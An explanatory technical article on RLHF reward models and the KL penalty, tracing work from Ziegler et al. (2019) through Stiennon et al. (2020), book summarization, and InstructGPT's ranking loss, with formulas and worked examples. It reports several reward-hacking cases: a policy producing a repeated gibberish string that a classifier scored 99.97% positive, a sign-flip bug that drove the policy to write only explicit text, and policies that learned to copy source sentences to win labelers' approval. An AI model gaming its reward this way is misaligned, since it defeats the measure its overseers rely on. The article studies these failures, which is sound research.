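The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the penalty can be applied token by token. In an example from Hugging Face, one training step changes the log-probabilities of a response's three tokens by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64, and the reward model gives the whole response 0.4. (Hugging Face's calculation omits the minus sign that the formula above requires.) With β = 0.15, the first two tokens receive rewards of 0.05 and 0.006, and the last receives 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305. The reward model's score arrives only at the end, but the penalty gives the policy some feedback at every token.

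Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty, which are easier to see when the logarithm is split into two terms:

R = r − β log π(y|x) + β log ρ(y|x)

The term −β log π, known in reinforcement learning as an entropy bonus, raises the reward for responses that are unlikely under the policy, which encourages varied outputs. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), which uses a similar penalty, describes the danger as collapse to a single high-scoring response. The term β log ρ raises the reward for responses that are likely under the starting model. This keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are more reliable. In the style tasks, this term also supplies part of the goal. The labelers judged only how happy or descriptive a continuation was, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep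 the text coherent and on topic.

The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The best policy under the penalty multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score. (Ziegler and colleagues write β times the reward in the exponent, so in that formula β must stand for the inverse of the penalty's strength.) Suppose response A scores one point higher than response B, but the starting model finds B a thousand times more likely. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the best policy prefers A by 22 to 1. With β = 0.5, the factor is only 7.4, and B stays far ahead. A large enough score can therefore outweigh the penalty for almost any departure from the starting model. Actual policies stop short of this optimum. In a test with a known reward, a significant gap remained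 after 2 million responses, the number used in the main experiments, and more training largely closed it.

One inconvenience was that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore set a target distance and let a controller adjust β:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

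new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats, e reaches its limit and β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates. The target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. For summaries, β stayed fixed at 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that early implementations adjusted the penalty to reach a target, while most modern ones keep it constant. The penalized reward itself became common, and *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) names Stiennon's and Ouyang's groups among those who adopted it.

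Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy to raise the score of an automatic sentiment classifier without the penalty that ties it to the starting model. It answered every one of the book excerpts they show with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated its outputs 99.97% positive on average. A second policy was trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, in place of the penalty. Its outputs varied more, but they were still gibberish and scored just as highly.

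A programming error accidentally demonstrated the same point. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained towards low scores. On its own, this mistake would usually produce incoherent text, because reversing the whole reward also turns the penalty for drifting into a bonus. But the error also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, which apparently turned the bonus back into a penalty, so the policy kept writing natural English as its scores fell. The instructions for the sentiment task told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt.

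The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only when it had finished. They suggest letting labelers stop the process when they see a problem, as workers can with the Andon cord in Toyota's factories. The episode is unusual because nothing was wrong with the labels, and a more accurate reward model would only have led the policy to the bad text sooner. Without the penalty, the same error would probably have produced harmless nonsense.

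### Scale, restarts and separate networks

The released code rescales the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the starting model's responses, so that a fixed β has the same strength from one reward model to the next. It does this both before and after training the reward model, by multiplying every score by one constant and adding another. For example, if the raw scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 4, it multiplies them by 0.25 and subtracts 0.5. A gap of one point then means one standard deviation of the starting model's scores, and no longer corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1.

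The convention also made it easier for the researchers to set their own penalties. Labelers find complete sentences easier to judge, so the program cut each continuation off at a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens. During training, any continuation without a full stop in that range got a fixed reward of −1, one standard deviation below the starting model's average.

Rescaling was especially important when the reward model changed during training. In the online version, labelers judged responses from the current policy throughout the run, as in 2017. The reward model trained once before policy training began and 19 more times during it. A formula set how many labels were due at each point, and policy training paused if too few had arrived. Three quarters of the labels due during training had to be in by the halfway point. In the offline version, labelers judged only responses from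 the starting model, and the reward model trained once.

In each of the 20 rounds, the researchers discarded the old reward model and trained a new one, starting from the pretrained GPT-2 with a new random head and passing once through all the labels collected so far. The 2017 system had instead kept training the same networks on the most recent labels. Starting over takes little compute because human labels are expensive and therefore few. With 60,000 labels and 32 per training step, a full pass takes fewer than 1,900 steps, and with 5,000 style labels and 8 per step it takes 625. The researchers made only one pass to reduce the risk of overfitting, since a network with 774 million parameters can easily memorize a few thousand choices if it is trained on them repeatedly.

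The reward model and the policy both started from GPT-2, and Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to keep them as one network with two heads. This would have saved computation, and they hoped it would also improve the reward model along with the policy, making the reward model harder to exploit. They couldn't make it work. The policy trained on 2 million responses and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, a ratio of more than 30 to 1. To stay good at both tasks, the shared network needed many passes over the labels, and it overfitted to them. Ziegler and colleagues cite the same problem as their reason for starting each new reward model from the pretrained model rather than the current policy. In the released code, the value function is a head on the policy network, but it learns from the same 2 million responses as the policy, so it doesn't have this imbalance.

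### Results on style

Before collecting human labels, the researchers tested the method with an automatic labeler, as Christiano's group had done. They trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon product reviews and treated its score as the true reward. The test used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. A reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices produced a policy nearly as good as one trained directly on the classifier's score.

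Training on 5,000 human labels was enough to produce policies that labelers preferred to the untuned model 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. (The paper's introduction gives 86% for the style tasks overall, but its table and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) give the separate figures.) The labelers compared continuations of 1,024 book excerpts, with the majority of three labelers deciding each comparison. Policies trained on 20,000 labels won only 52% and 53% of comparisons with those trained on 5,000. Labeling samples from the current policy (online) rather than only from the starting model (offline) also made little difference. The two versions tied at 50% for sentiment, and the online version won 52% of comparisons for descriptiveness.

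The sentiment policy trained on 5,000 human labels also beat the one trained on the Amazon classifier in 77% of comparisons. The classifier had been trained to recognize satisfaction in customer reviews, which isn't quite the same as happiness in a story. In one scene, its policy had a character announce, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it," while the policy trained on human labels had the characters smile at each other. This supports the main argument for learning a reward from people, that a few thousand judgments about the actual task can be more useful than an existing score for a similar one.

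Offline labels were enough here, though they had seriously hurt performance in Atari. The starting model already wrote plausible English in a range of moods, so its outputs covered most of what the reward model had to learn, unlike those of an untrained Atari player. The penalty also kept the trained policy's outputs close to the texts that the labelers had judged.

### Summaries and copying

Summarization was harder, and its main policies used 60,000 labels, collected online. The table shows how often, across 1,024 posts or articles, at least two of three labelers preferred the main policy's summary to the alternative.

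| Main policy compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The same, then trained on 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| Policy with 60,000 offline labels | 64% | 65% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |

Online data collection now made a difference, though a smaller one than the paper's introduction implies. The introduction gives the figure for Reddit posts as 71% rather than 64%. The effect of more labels is unclear. The policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 on news but lost to it on Reddit posts, where it won only 40% of comparisons. Each version was trained only once, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that runs vary considerably and that some of the gaps may be noise.

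The results in the last two rows are strange because labelers overwhelmingly preferred the policy's summaries to those written by people, but liked the first three sentences of the text even better. The ROUGE ranking was different, with the main policy below the model trained on human-written summaries on both datasets.

This was because the policy had mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries directly from the post and 98% of those in its news summaries directly from the article, compared with about 1% and 3% in the human-written references. The network's design did not encourage copying. A policy first trained on human-written summaries copied only 6% and 30% of its sentences after the same kind of training on labels.

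The policies did at least copy selectively. On news articles, 78% of summaries began with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% did when the article opened with an uninformative label such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% for posts that began with "hi", "so" or similar. Ziegler and colleagues call the policies "smart copiers" for this reason, but they don't attribute the selectivity to the reward model. The untuned model also skipped such openings, so the reward model may have learned only to prefer copied text.

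They offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, and didn't mention copying. The untuned model sometimes copied a sentence, the copied sentence was usually true, labelers picked it, and training made copying more common. The researchers' own check of 30 summaries per dataset fits this account:

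| | Accurate, Reddit posts | Accurate, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same, then trained on 60,000 labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Main policy | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that used their own words often introduced errors by swapping names or combining sentences. A careful labeler should prefer accurate copied text to a fluent but false sentence. On this account, the reward model learned the preferences described in the labeling instructions, which were incomplete.

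But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copies to the human-written references, which were mostly accurate. The other explanation is that labelers were taking a shortcut. Checking whether a summary repeats the text is faster than checking whether a paraphrase is accurate, so labelers who wanted to work fast could choose the copy. OpenAI reports that the researchers disagreed with the labelers and found that the references captured the overall message better. If so, the reward model had accurately learned a preference that its designers didn't want.

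The comparison with the references was not entirely fair, because some of the references were poor. One of the randomly selected Reddit summaries shown in the paper reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The program also made the policy's summaries end between the 55th and 75th token, while the references kept their original lengths, and longer summaries may have looked more informative. Still, many references would have to be bad to explain why they lost in 96% of cases, and the labelers also preferred the first three sentences to the references in 97%.

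Agreement between people gives some further evidence. For 5% of the questions, five different labelers each gave an answer, and two of the researchers later answered 100 of these questions for each of two tasks. The figures below show how often two people picked the same response out of four. Guessing would give 25%.

| | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
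| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On summaries, labelers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, which is what a shared shortcut would produce. On sentiment, they agreed with the researchers more than with one another, so their disagreements look more like ordinary carelessness or differences in taste. This contrast is easy to miss in the paper's running text, which gives 38% and 46% as the agreement rates between researchers and labelers, while the table gives them as the rates between pairs of labelers. The evidence is only suggestive, because the figures involving researchers have a margin of about 5 points and all the questions used responses from the untuned model, which copied far less than the trained policies.

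Even two researchers who knew what they wanted disagreed on almost 4 choices in 10. Often all four summaries were flawed, and the labeler had to decide whether a missing point was worse than a clumsy sentence. When honest people disagree this often, it takes many choices to show that a labeler is careless.

Online collection made such labelers even harder to catch. Ziegler and colleagues hired the labelers through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, which mixed in test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed. The test questions used responses from the untuned model, so they began to look different from the real questions as the policy changed. Answers had to come back within about half an hour, and by the time the company identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that label quality had limited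 their results more than anything else, and planned to collect the next labels in large batches.

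## What did the 2020 summarization work change?

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy that copied sentences from the source text, and their labelers preferred the copies. They attributed this to low-quality labels. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, kept the training loop, the KL penalty and the Reddit posts. They changed how they collected labels, how large the networks were, and which weights each network started from.

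The researchers also narrowed the task, partly to make the policy's summaries and the reference summaries closer in length. The 2020 dataset keeps only posts from forums that a general reader can follow, and only those where the poster wrote a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, which leaves 123,169 posts. The researchers stopped training on news articles because copying an article's opening sentences works so well as a summary that there is little room to show an improvement.

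### Labels in large batches

In the 2019 online system, a bug in labeling, reward-model training or policy training broke the whole run, and Ziegler's team often had to switch temporarily to offline training to debug one part. The 2020 team instead alternated between collecting labels and training. They sent labelers a large batch of pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on all the labels collected so far, trained policies against that fixed model, and included some of those policies' summaries in later batches. This also gave them time to check labelers' work before training a reward model on it.

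The batches also contained human-written references, summaries from SFT models, and best-of-n samples, each the highest-scoring of several SFT summaries according to an earlier reward model. The project produced four generations of reward model, which the paper's appendix calls rm1 to rm4.

| Reward model | Parameters | Main new sources of summaries in its training data |
|---|---|---|
| rm1 | 1.3B | A 750M SFT model and the human references |
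| rm2 | 6.7B | Larger SFT models, and best-of-n samples chosen by rm1 |
| rm3 | 1.3B and 6.7B | A policy trained against rm1, and best-of-n samples chosen by rm2 |
| rm4 | 1.3B and 6.7B | Policies trained against rm3, and best-of-n samples chosen by rm3 |

From rm2 onwards, the data include summaries that an earlier reward model had rated highly. If that model had overrated them, labelers could rate them lower, and the next reward model could learn from the correction. Continued labeling also corrected the reward model in Atari, but here the corrections come more slowly. Between batches of labels, only the KL penalty restrains a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues chose the sources of summaries as they went along, and think a simpler scheme could probably reproduce their results.

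Labelers' standards can shift during a long project. To detect this, OpenAI included comparisons between SFT summaries and human references in most batches. How often labelers preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant.

### Training the labelers

The labelers came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and from two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Before writing the instructions, the researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements. New labelers then had paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. They could ask questions in a chat room, got regular feedback and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

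In the 2020 work, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. This step was meant to bring out ambiguities that someone who had just read the post might miss. It probably also made the 2019 shortcut of checking for copying harder to take, because labelers had to read each summary for its meaning before they had the original to compare it with.

When comparing two summaries from the 1.3B SFT model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), so the first rate isn't clearly higher. The 2019 rates were lower partly because people chose among four summaries, which makes agreement by chance less likely. The table therefore also gives each rate on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

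| | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |

The researchers agreed with one another about as often as before, so the task had not become much clearer. But the labelers' agreement with researchers rose from slightly better than chance to about the level of agreement among researchers. The comparison with the earlier figures is rough, because the 2020 figures leave out cases where either person was indifferent, which tends to raise agreement. Across the whole training set for the reward model, the estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was 73%, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

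The team collected only one label for most pairs so that the same labeling effort would cover more pairs. More labels per pair would have reduced the noise. When three labelers judged the same pair, their majority choice agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler.

### Back to two summaries

Labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four, so the loss returned to the pairwise form. A choice between two carries at most one bit of information, compared with two bits for a choice among four, so each reading of a post yielded less information. But near-duplicate summaries could no longer split the vote.

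Labelers answered on a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. Training used only which summary the labeler favored, but the researchers used the labeler's confidence to filter the validation data. For each labeler, they estimated how confident an answer had to be for its expected agreement with the researchers' own judgments to reach 80%, and they used only answers above that level to choose among trained reward models.

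The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, close to the 60,000 labels used for the main Reddit policy of 2019, and each new label could carry less information than an old one. The number of labels therefore can't explain the much better results, although larger networks could explain part of the improvement.

### New starting points for the networks

The new models were transformers in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, against 774 million in 2019. PPO needs four of them at once: the policy, a fixed copy of the SFT model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. The reward model, policy and value function were always the same size. A 6.7B run therefore involved about 27 billion parameters, half of them in training. (How the reward model's accuracy depends on its size comes up later, with InstructGPT's choice of a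 6B model.)

In the main 2019 summarization runs, the reward model started from plain GPT-2. In 2020 it started from the SFT model, with a new random scalar head. The SFT model had already trained on more than 100,000 posts and their summaries, so its internal representation presumably contained more about how a summary relates to its post. Many other things changed at the same time, and the results don't isolate the effect of this change.

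Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model for a single pass through the comparisons, in batches of 64. For a dataset of the released size, that is only about a thousand training steps. With so little training, the order of the data and the random starting weights of the head both affected the result, so they trained each reward model with three to ten random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also tried at least seven learning rates.

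After training, "Learning to summarize from human feedback" only shifted the scores so that the human references averaged 0. Unlike the 2019 rescaling, a shift leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so they can again be read as log-odds, which makes the KL penalty easier to interpret. The penalty's strength β was 0.05 in both main runs. The 1.3B policy ended up 18 nats from the SFT model and the 6.7B policy 14 nats, so the average deductions were 0.9 and 0.7 points.

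The biggest change was to the value function, which in 2019 had been a head on the policy network and shared almost all its weights. Early in training, the value function's predictions are poor, so the corrections are large. In a shared network, those corrections also change the layers the policy uses to generate text. Stiennon and colleagues found that this could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining, so they gave the value function its own network.

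Using a separate network for the value function also let OpenAI initialize it with the reward model's weights. The two networks have closely related tasks, because the value function has to predict the reward model's score, minus any penalties still to come, from an unfinished summary. At the last token, the two tasks are nearly the same. The value function therefore starts with much of what it needs, but it still has to learn to predict the score when a summary is only ten tokens in.

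In an ablation, the policy reached a clearly higher reward with a separate value network than with a shared one, though the separate network required more memory. Reward was measured by the reward model's score, so the result is evidence of better optimization, not direct evidence of better summaries. The ablation compared separate and shared weights, so it doesn't show how much the value network's new starting point contributed.

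### How good the summaries were

In the main test described in OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labelers compared each model's summaries of validation-set posts with those written by the original posters. They preferred the 1.3B policy's summary to the poster's 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

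The gap reflects the references as much as the method. A model that imitated the references perfectly would win half of its comparisons with them, so adding parameters to a pure imitator probably would not raise its win rate much above 50%. The reward model does not have this limit, because labelers can recognize a better summary than the one the author wrote. The natural control would have been a supervised model trained on carefully written summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues lacked the resources to collect enough of them after spending thousands of labeler hours on the comparisons.

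The 6.7B policy did better still, winning about 70%, but its summaries also tended to be longer than the references, and within the 48-token limit labelers liked longer summaries. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It works like a Bradley–Terry model of whole policies, with an extra term for length:

log-odds that A's summary wins = s(A) − s(B) + c · log(length of A's summary / length of B's summary)

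Here, s is a policy's strength and c measures how much labelers favour length. Setting the last term to zero gives the expected result for summaries of equal length. This correction lowered the policies' win rates against the references by about 5 points, leaving the 6.7B policy at about 65%, so length explains some of the advantage but not most of it. The correction applies only to the reported results. The reward model still learned from labels that favoured longer summaries, and the policy was trained on the reward model's scores.

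Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policies beat the supervised models on all four, most clearly on coverage. The 6.7B policy got an overall rating of 7 for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the reference summaries and 20% for the 6.7B supervised model.

Copying had been the main problem in 2019, but in 2020 simple baselines that copied sentences from Reddit posts did poorly in human evaluations. The trained policies also copied less than the pretrained models did. On news articles, labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries, but this time the researchers checked and generally agreed with them, so a preference for copied text is evidently not always a sign of careless labeling.

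Without training on news summaries, the 6.7B policy summarized news articles almost as well as a 6.7B model trained on the news references, and its summaries had about half as many tokens. This suggests that the policy had learned something from the labels about summarizing in general, as well as about summarizing Reddit posts.

The 2020 evaluation kept a weakness from 2019 by relying on the project's own labelers. Ziegler and colleagues had called it "perilous" to let the same pool of labelers train a model and then evaluate it, because a high win rate might only mean that the model had learned those labelers' quirks. In 2020, however, the labelers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time on the main evaluation, about as often as they agreed with one another. That is good evidence that the policies learned what the researchers wanted, though other readers might want something else from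 a summary.

Training the 6.7B policy took a lot of compute. It used about 320 GPU-days to write and learn from a million summaries, or roughly 28 seconds of one GPU's time per summary. Even with good labels, a policy can also raise its reward model score past the point where its summaries improve. Later experiments in the paper measured this effect.

### From posts to books

In 2021, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their system splits a book into passages of about 600 tokens and summarizes each one. It then joins ten to thirteen of these summaries, summarizes the result, and repeats the process until one summary covers the whole book. A single policy, built on GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters, writes the summaries at every level. Labelers can judge any one step in minutes, whereas reading a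 whole book took them more than 12 hours on average.

Wu's team kept most of the 2020 reward-model recipe. They again added a randomly initialized head to the network, trained for one pass through the data, often trained several seeds and kept the best, and shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. They were unsure whether the shift did much for training, though it made runs slightly easier to compare. They also initialized the value function from the reward model's weights and reported that this helped learning, which supports a design choice that the 2020 ablation had left unresolved.

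The main change to the labels was that labelers had to imagine each summary had a budget equal to its own length and say which summary had used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality. This goes further than the statistical correction of 2020 because it keeps the preference for longer text out of the labels, and so out of the reward model.

Wu and colleagues also collected more comparisons per reading of a passage. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and each comparison another 1.5, so labelers usually compared all three pairs among three summaries of the same passage. This cut the estimated time per comparison from 4 minutes to 2.3, and the actual time was 1.8 minutes. The three answers overlap, since a labeler who prefers A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C. Three summaries can be ordered in six ways, so the answers carry at most log₂ 6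 ≈ 2.6 bits instead of 3.

The cheaper comparisons made it possible to run a test that was missing in 2020, in which the same trained labelers wrote summaries and compared them, and 6B models were trained on different mixtures of the two. A policy trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as a model that imitated 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model that imitated 20,000. Comparisons were also more than three times as fast to collect as written summaries, which took 6.5 minutes each, including reading. The advantage in 2020 therefore wasn't only a result of poor Reddit references, but it appears once a model can already write reasonable summaries, and before that another good written summary helps about as much as another comparison.

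Starting each new reward model from the previous one and training it only on labels collected since then saved computation with no clear effect on quality. A reward model trained to predict 1-to-7 ratings was about as accurate as one trained on comparisons, much as Böhm's group had found in 2019. Starting each new policy from the previous one was riskier. At one point the policy strongly favoured summaries that began with a character's name and "reflects", so the team went back to starting every policy from the latest supervised model.

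The reward model had a new limitation because labelers judged each summary only against the text the policy had received. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of machine-written summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the policy summarized this as a marriage proposal. A higher-level summary that repeated such a mistake would count as accurate. Errors therefore accumulated from level to level, and ratings for whole books were much lower than for any single step. The best 175B policy clearly beat its supervised counterpart, and just over 5% of its book summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average they were still rated far below human ones.

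The last 175B policy, trained with more data from all levels of the books, was noticeably worse than the one before it. The reward model's loss and accuracy had not fallen much on the lower-level tasks, so Wu and colleagues suspected the problem was mainly elsewhere in the reinforcement learning. They could not rule out that the reward model had become less reliable on the summaries the policy produced during training. Its accuracy on existing comparisons would not necessarily show this.

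## How did InstructGPT train its reward model on rankings of four to nine answers?

For the book summaries of 2021, labelers usually compared three summaries of a passage instead of two, because reading the passage took most of their time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank K answers to a prompt, with K between four and nine. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. But these comparisons overlap, since each answer appears in several of them, and when OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were separate, a single pass through the data overfit the reward model.

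### What the labelers ranked

The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts. OpenAI's customers had typed 26,584 of them (80%) into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and labelers wrote the other 6,623. Another 17,887 prompts were for validation, 14,399 from customers and 3,488 from labelers. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts (89%) for the SFT model, so the reward model's prompts were a much better sample of what customers asked for.

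Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most about 200 from any one customer. They also kept each customer's prompts within a single split of the data, so validation accuracy measures how well the reward model does on prompts from customers who were not in its training data.

Summarization, the whole subject of the 2020 work, made up only 4.2% of these requests. Nearly half (45.6%) were for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, followed by open questions (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%). In the 2020 work, the researchers could discuss with labelers what makes a good summary, but the InstructGPT labelers had to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted, and they skipped a prompt if that was very unclear.

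OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to rank answers. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, and wrote their own answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, and made the final choice subjectively.

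Labeling had two stages. The labeler first rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. On a second screen, the labeler ranked all the answers. The reward model was trained on the ranking, but the ratings also helped by making the labeler consider each answer separately before ranking up to nine of them. The interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

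Most of the answers came from supervised models and some from policies that OpenAI had already trained with PPO.

While producing the training data, labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the policy trained towards a somewhat different target from the one on which labelers later graded it. Ouyang and colleagues knew this, but putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request. They thought the answer probably depends on the application, and worried that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

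### All the pairs from one prompt in one step

A ranking of K answers without ties yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The full training set therefore yields between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before excluding ties, depending on how long the rankings were. The dataset released with the 2020 work has about 65,000 comparisons.

Each answer belongs to K−1 pairs. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset and training as in 2020 would make the network train on the same answer up to eight times in one pass, with updates to its weights in between. Ouyang and colleagues had found that the reward model tends to overfit when it trains on the same data twice, and shuffling the pairs would cause this repetition within the first pass.

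An answer that the labeler ranked first out of nine wins all eight of its pairs. After training on the first few of these pairs, the network can reduce its loss on the rest by recognizing the answer's text and giving it a high score, without learning anything about why the answer was better.

OpenAI's solution was to make the prompt, with all its answers, the unit of training. The network scores the K answers, and the loss for the prompt is the average over its pairs:

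loss(x) = −(1/M) Σ log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The sum runs over all M = K(K−1)/2 pairs from prompt x. Each training step averages this loss over a batch of 64 prompts. The published formula divides by the number of pairs and also averages over them. Taken literally, it would divide twice, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.

The training program dropped tied pairs, so some rankings had fewer than K(K−1)/2 pairs. The paper doesn't specify whether the divisor M shrinks to match. If M stays fixed, a prompt with many ties has less weight in the loss.

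Grouping uses the same pairs but processes all of a prompt's pairs together. Training scores all K answers with the same weights, sums each score's gradients across the pairs, and updates the weights once. The prompt isn't used again after that update, so memorizing an answer brings no benefit later in the pass.

Ouyang and colleagues report much better validation accuracy and loss with this arrangement, though they give no figures. Repetition is a plausible explanation for the difference, but grouping also changed the number of updates and the weight of each prompt. With 64 prompts per batch, a pass through the data takes 519 updates, whereas shuffled pairs in batches of 64, the size used in 2020, would take at least 3,100. In a shuffled dataset, a prompt with nine answers supplies six times as many pairs as a prompt with four, whereas averaging within each prompt gives the two equal weight.

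Grouping also saves a lot of computation. Processing the 36 pairs from nine answers separately takes 72 passes through the network, two per pair, but processing them together takes only nine because the scores are reused. In general, grouping reduces the number of passes by a factor of K−1. A full batch of 64 prompts with nine answers each contains 2,304 pairs and needs 576 passes instead of 4,608. Each pass runs a 6-billion-parameter network on a prompt and an answer of up to 1,000 tokens each, while subtracting one score from another takes almost no computation.

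In outline, the training loop looks like this, on the assumption that M counts only the pairs that remain after ties:

```
for each batch of 64 prompts:
    total = 0
    for each prompt x in the batch:
        for each answer y[i] to x:
            r[i] = reward_model(x, y[i])        # K passes
        losses = []
        for each pair (i, j) with y[i] ranked above y[j]:
            losses.append(-log(sigmoid(r[i] - r[j])))
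        total = total + mean(losses)
    update the weights once, to reduce total / 64
```

### An example with four answers

Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and the reward model currently gives them scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.5 and −1.0. It has B and C the wrong way round, though only just. The ranking gives six pairs:

| Pair, preferred answer first | Difference in score | Predicted probability of the labeler's choice | Loss |
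|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| A and D | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| B and C | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| B and D | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| C and D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The losses for the six pairs add up to 2.05, so the loss for the prompt, which is their average, is about 0.34. A network that gave all four answers the same score would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69. The misordered pair, B and C, has the largest loss, 36% of the total.

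Each score appears in three pairs, so the slope of the loss with respect to that score is a sum of three terms. Take B. It lost to A, and that pair contributes the predicted probability that B would win, σ(0.4 − 1.2) = 0.310. It beat C and D, and those pairs contribute the predicted probabilities that B would lose, with a minus sign: σ(0.5 − 0.4) = 0.525 and σ(−1.0 − 0.4) = 0.198. Altogether,

slope for B = (0.310 − 0.525 − 0.198) / 6 = −0.069

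A negative slope means that a higher score for B lowers the loss, so the training step raises B's score. The pair with A pushes the score down, but the two pairs that B won have a larger combined effect in the other direction.

There is a simpler way to write this sum. Adding up the predicted probabilities that an answer beats each of the others gives its predicted number of wins, and the slope is

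slope = (predicted wins − actual wins) / M

| Answer | Predicted wins | Actual wins | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.26 | 3 | +0.124 |
| B | 1.59 | 2 | +0.069 |
| C | 1.67 | 1 | −0.112 |
| D | 0.48 | 0 | −0.080 |

The push on each score is the slope with its sign reversed. An answer's score rises if it won more often than predicted and falls if it won less often, much as a chess player's Elo rating changes after a tournament. C's score gets a stronger downward push than D's, even though D is the worst answer, because D's score is already low. The four pushes add up to zero because comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

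These numbers are the training signal at the network's output. The update converts them into changes to weights that all the scores share, so the scores will not move in exactly these proportions.

### One pass through the data

The reward model had 6 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for one pass through the training set, in batches of 64 prompts. The learning rate began at 9 × 10⁻⁶ and fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that by the end. Changing the learning rate by up to 50%, or changing its schedule, made little difference. After training, they added a constant to all the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

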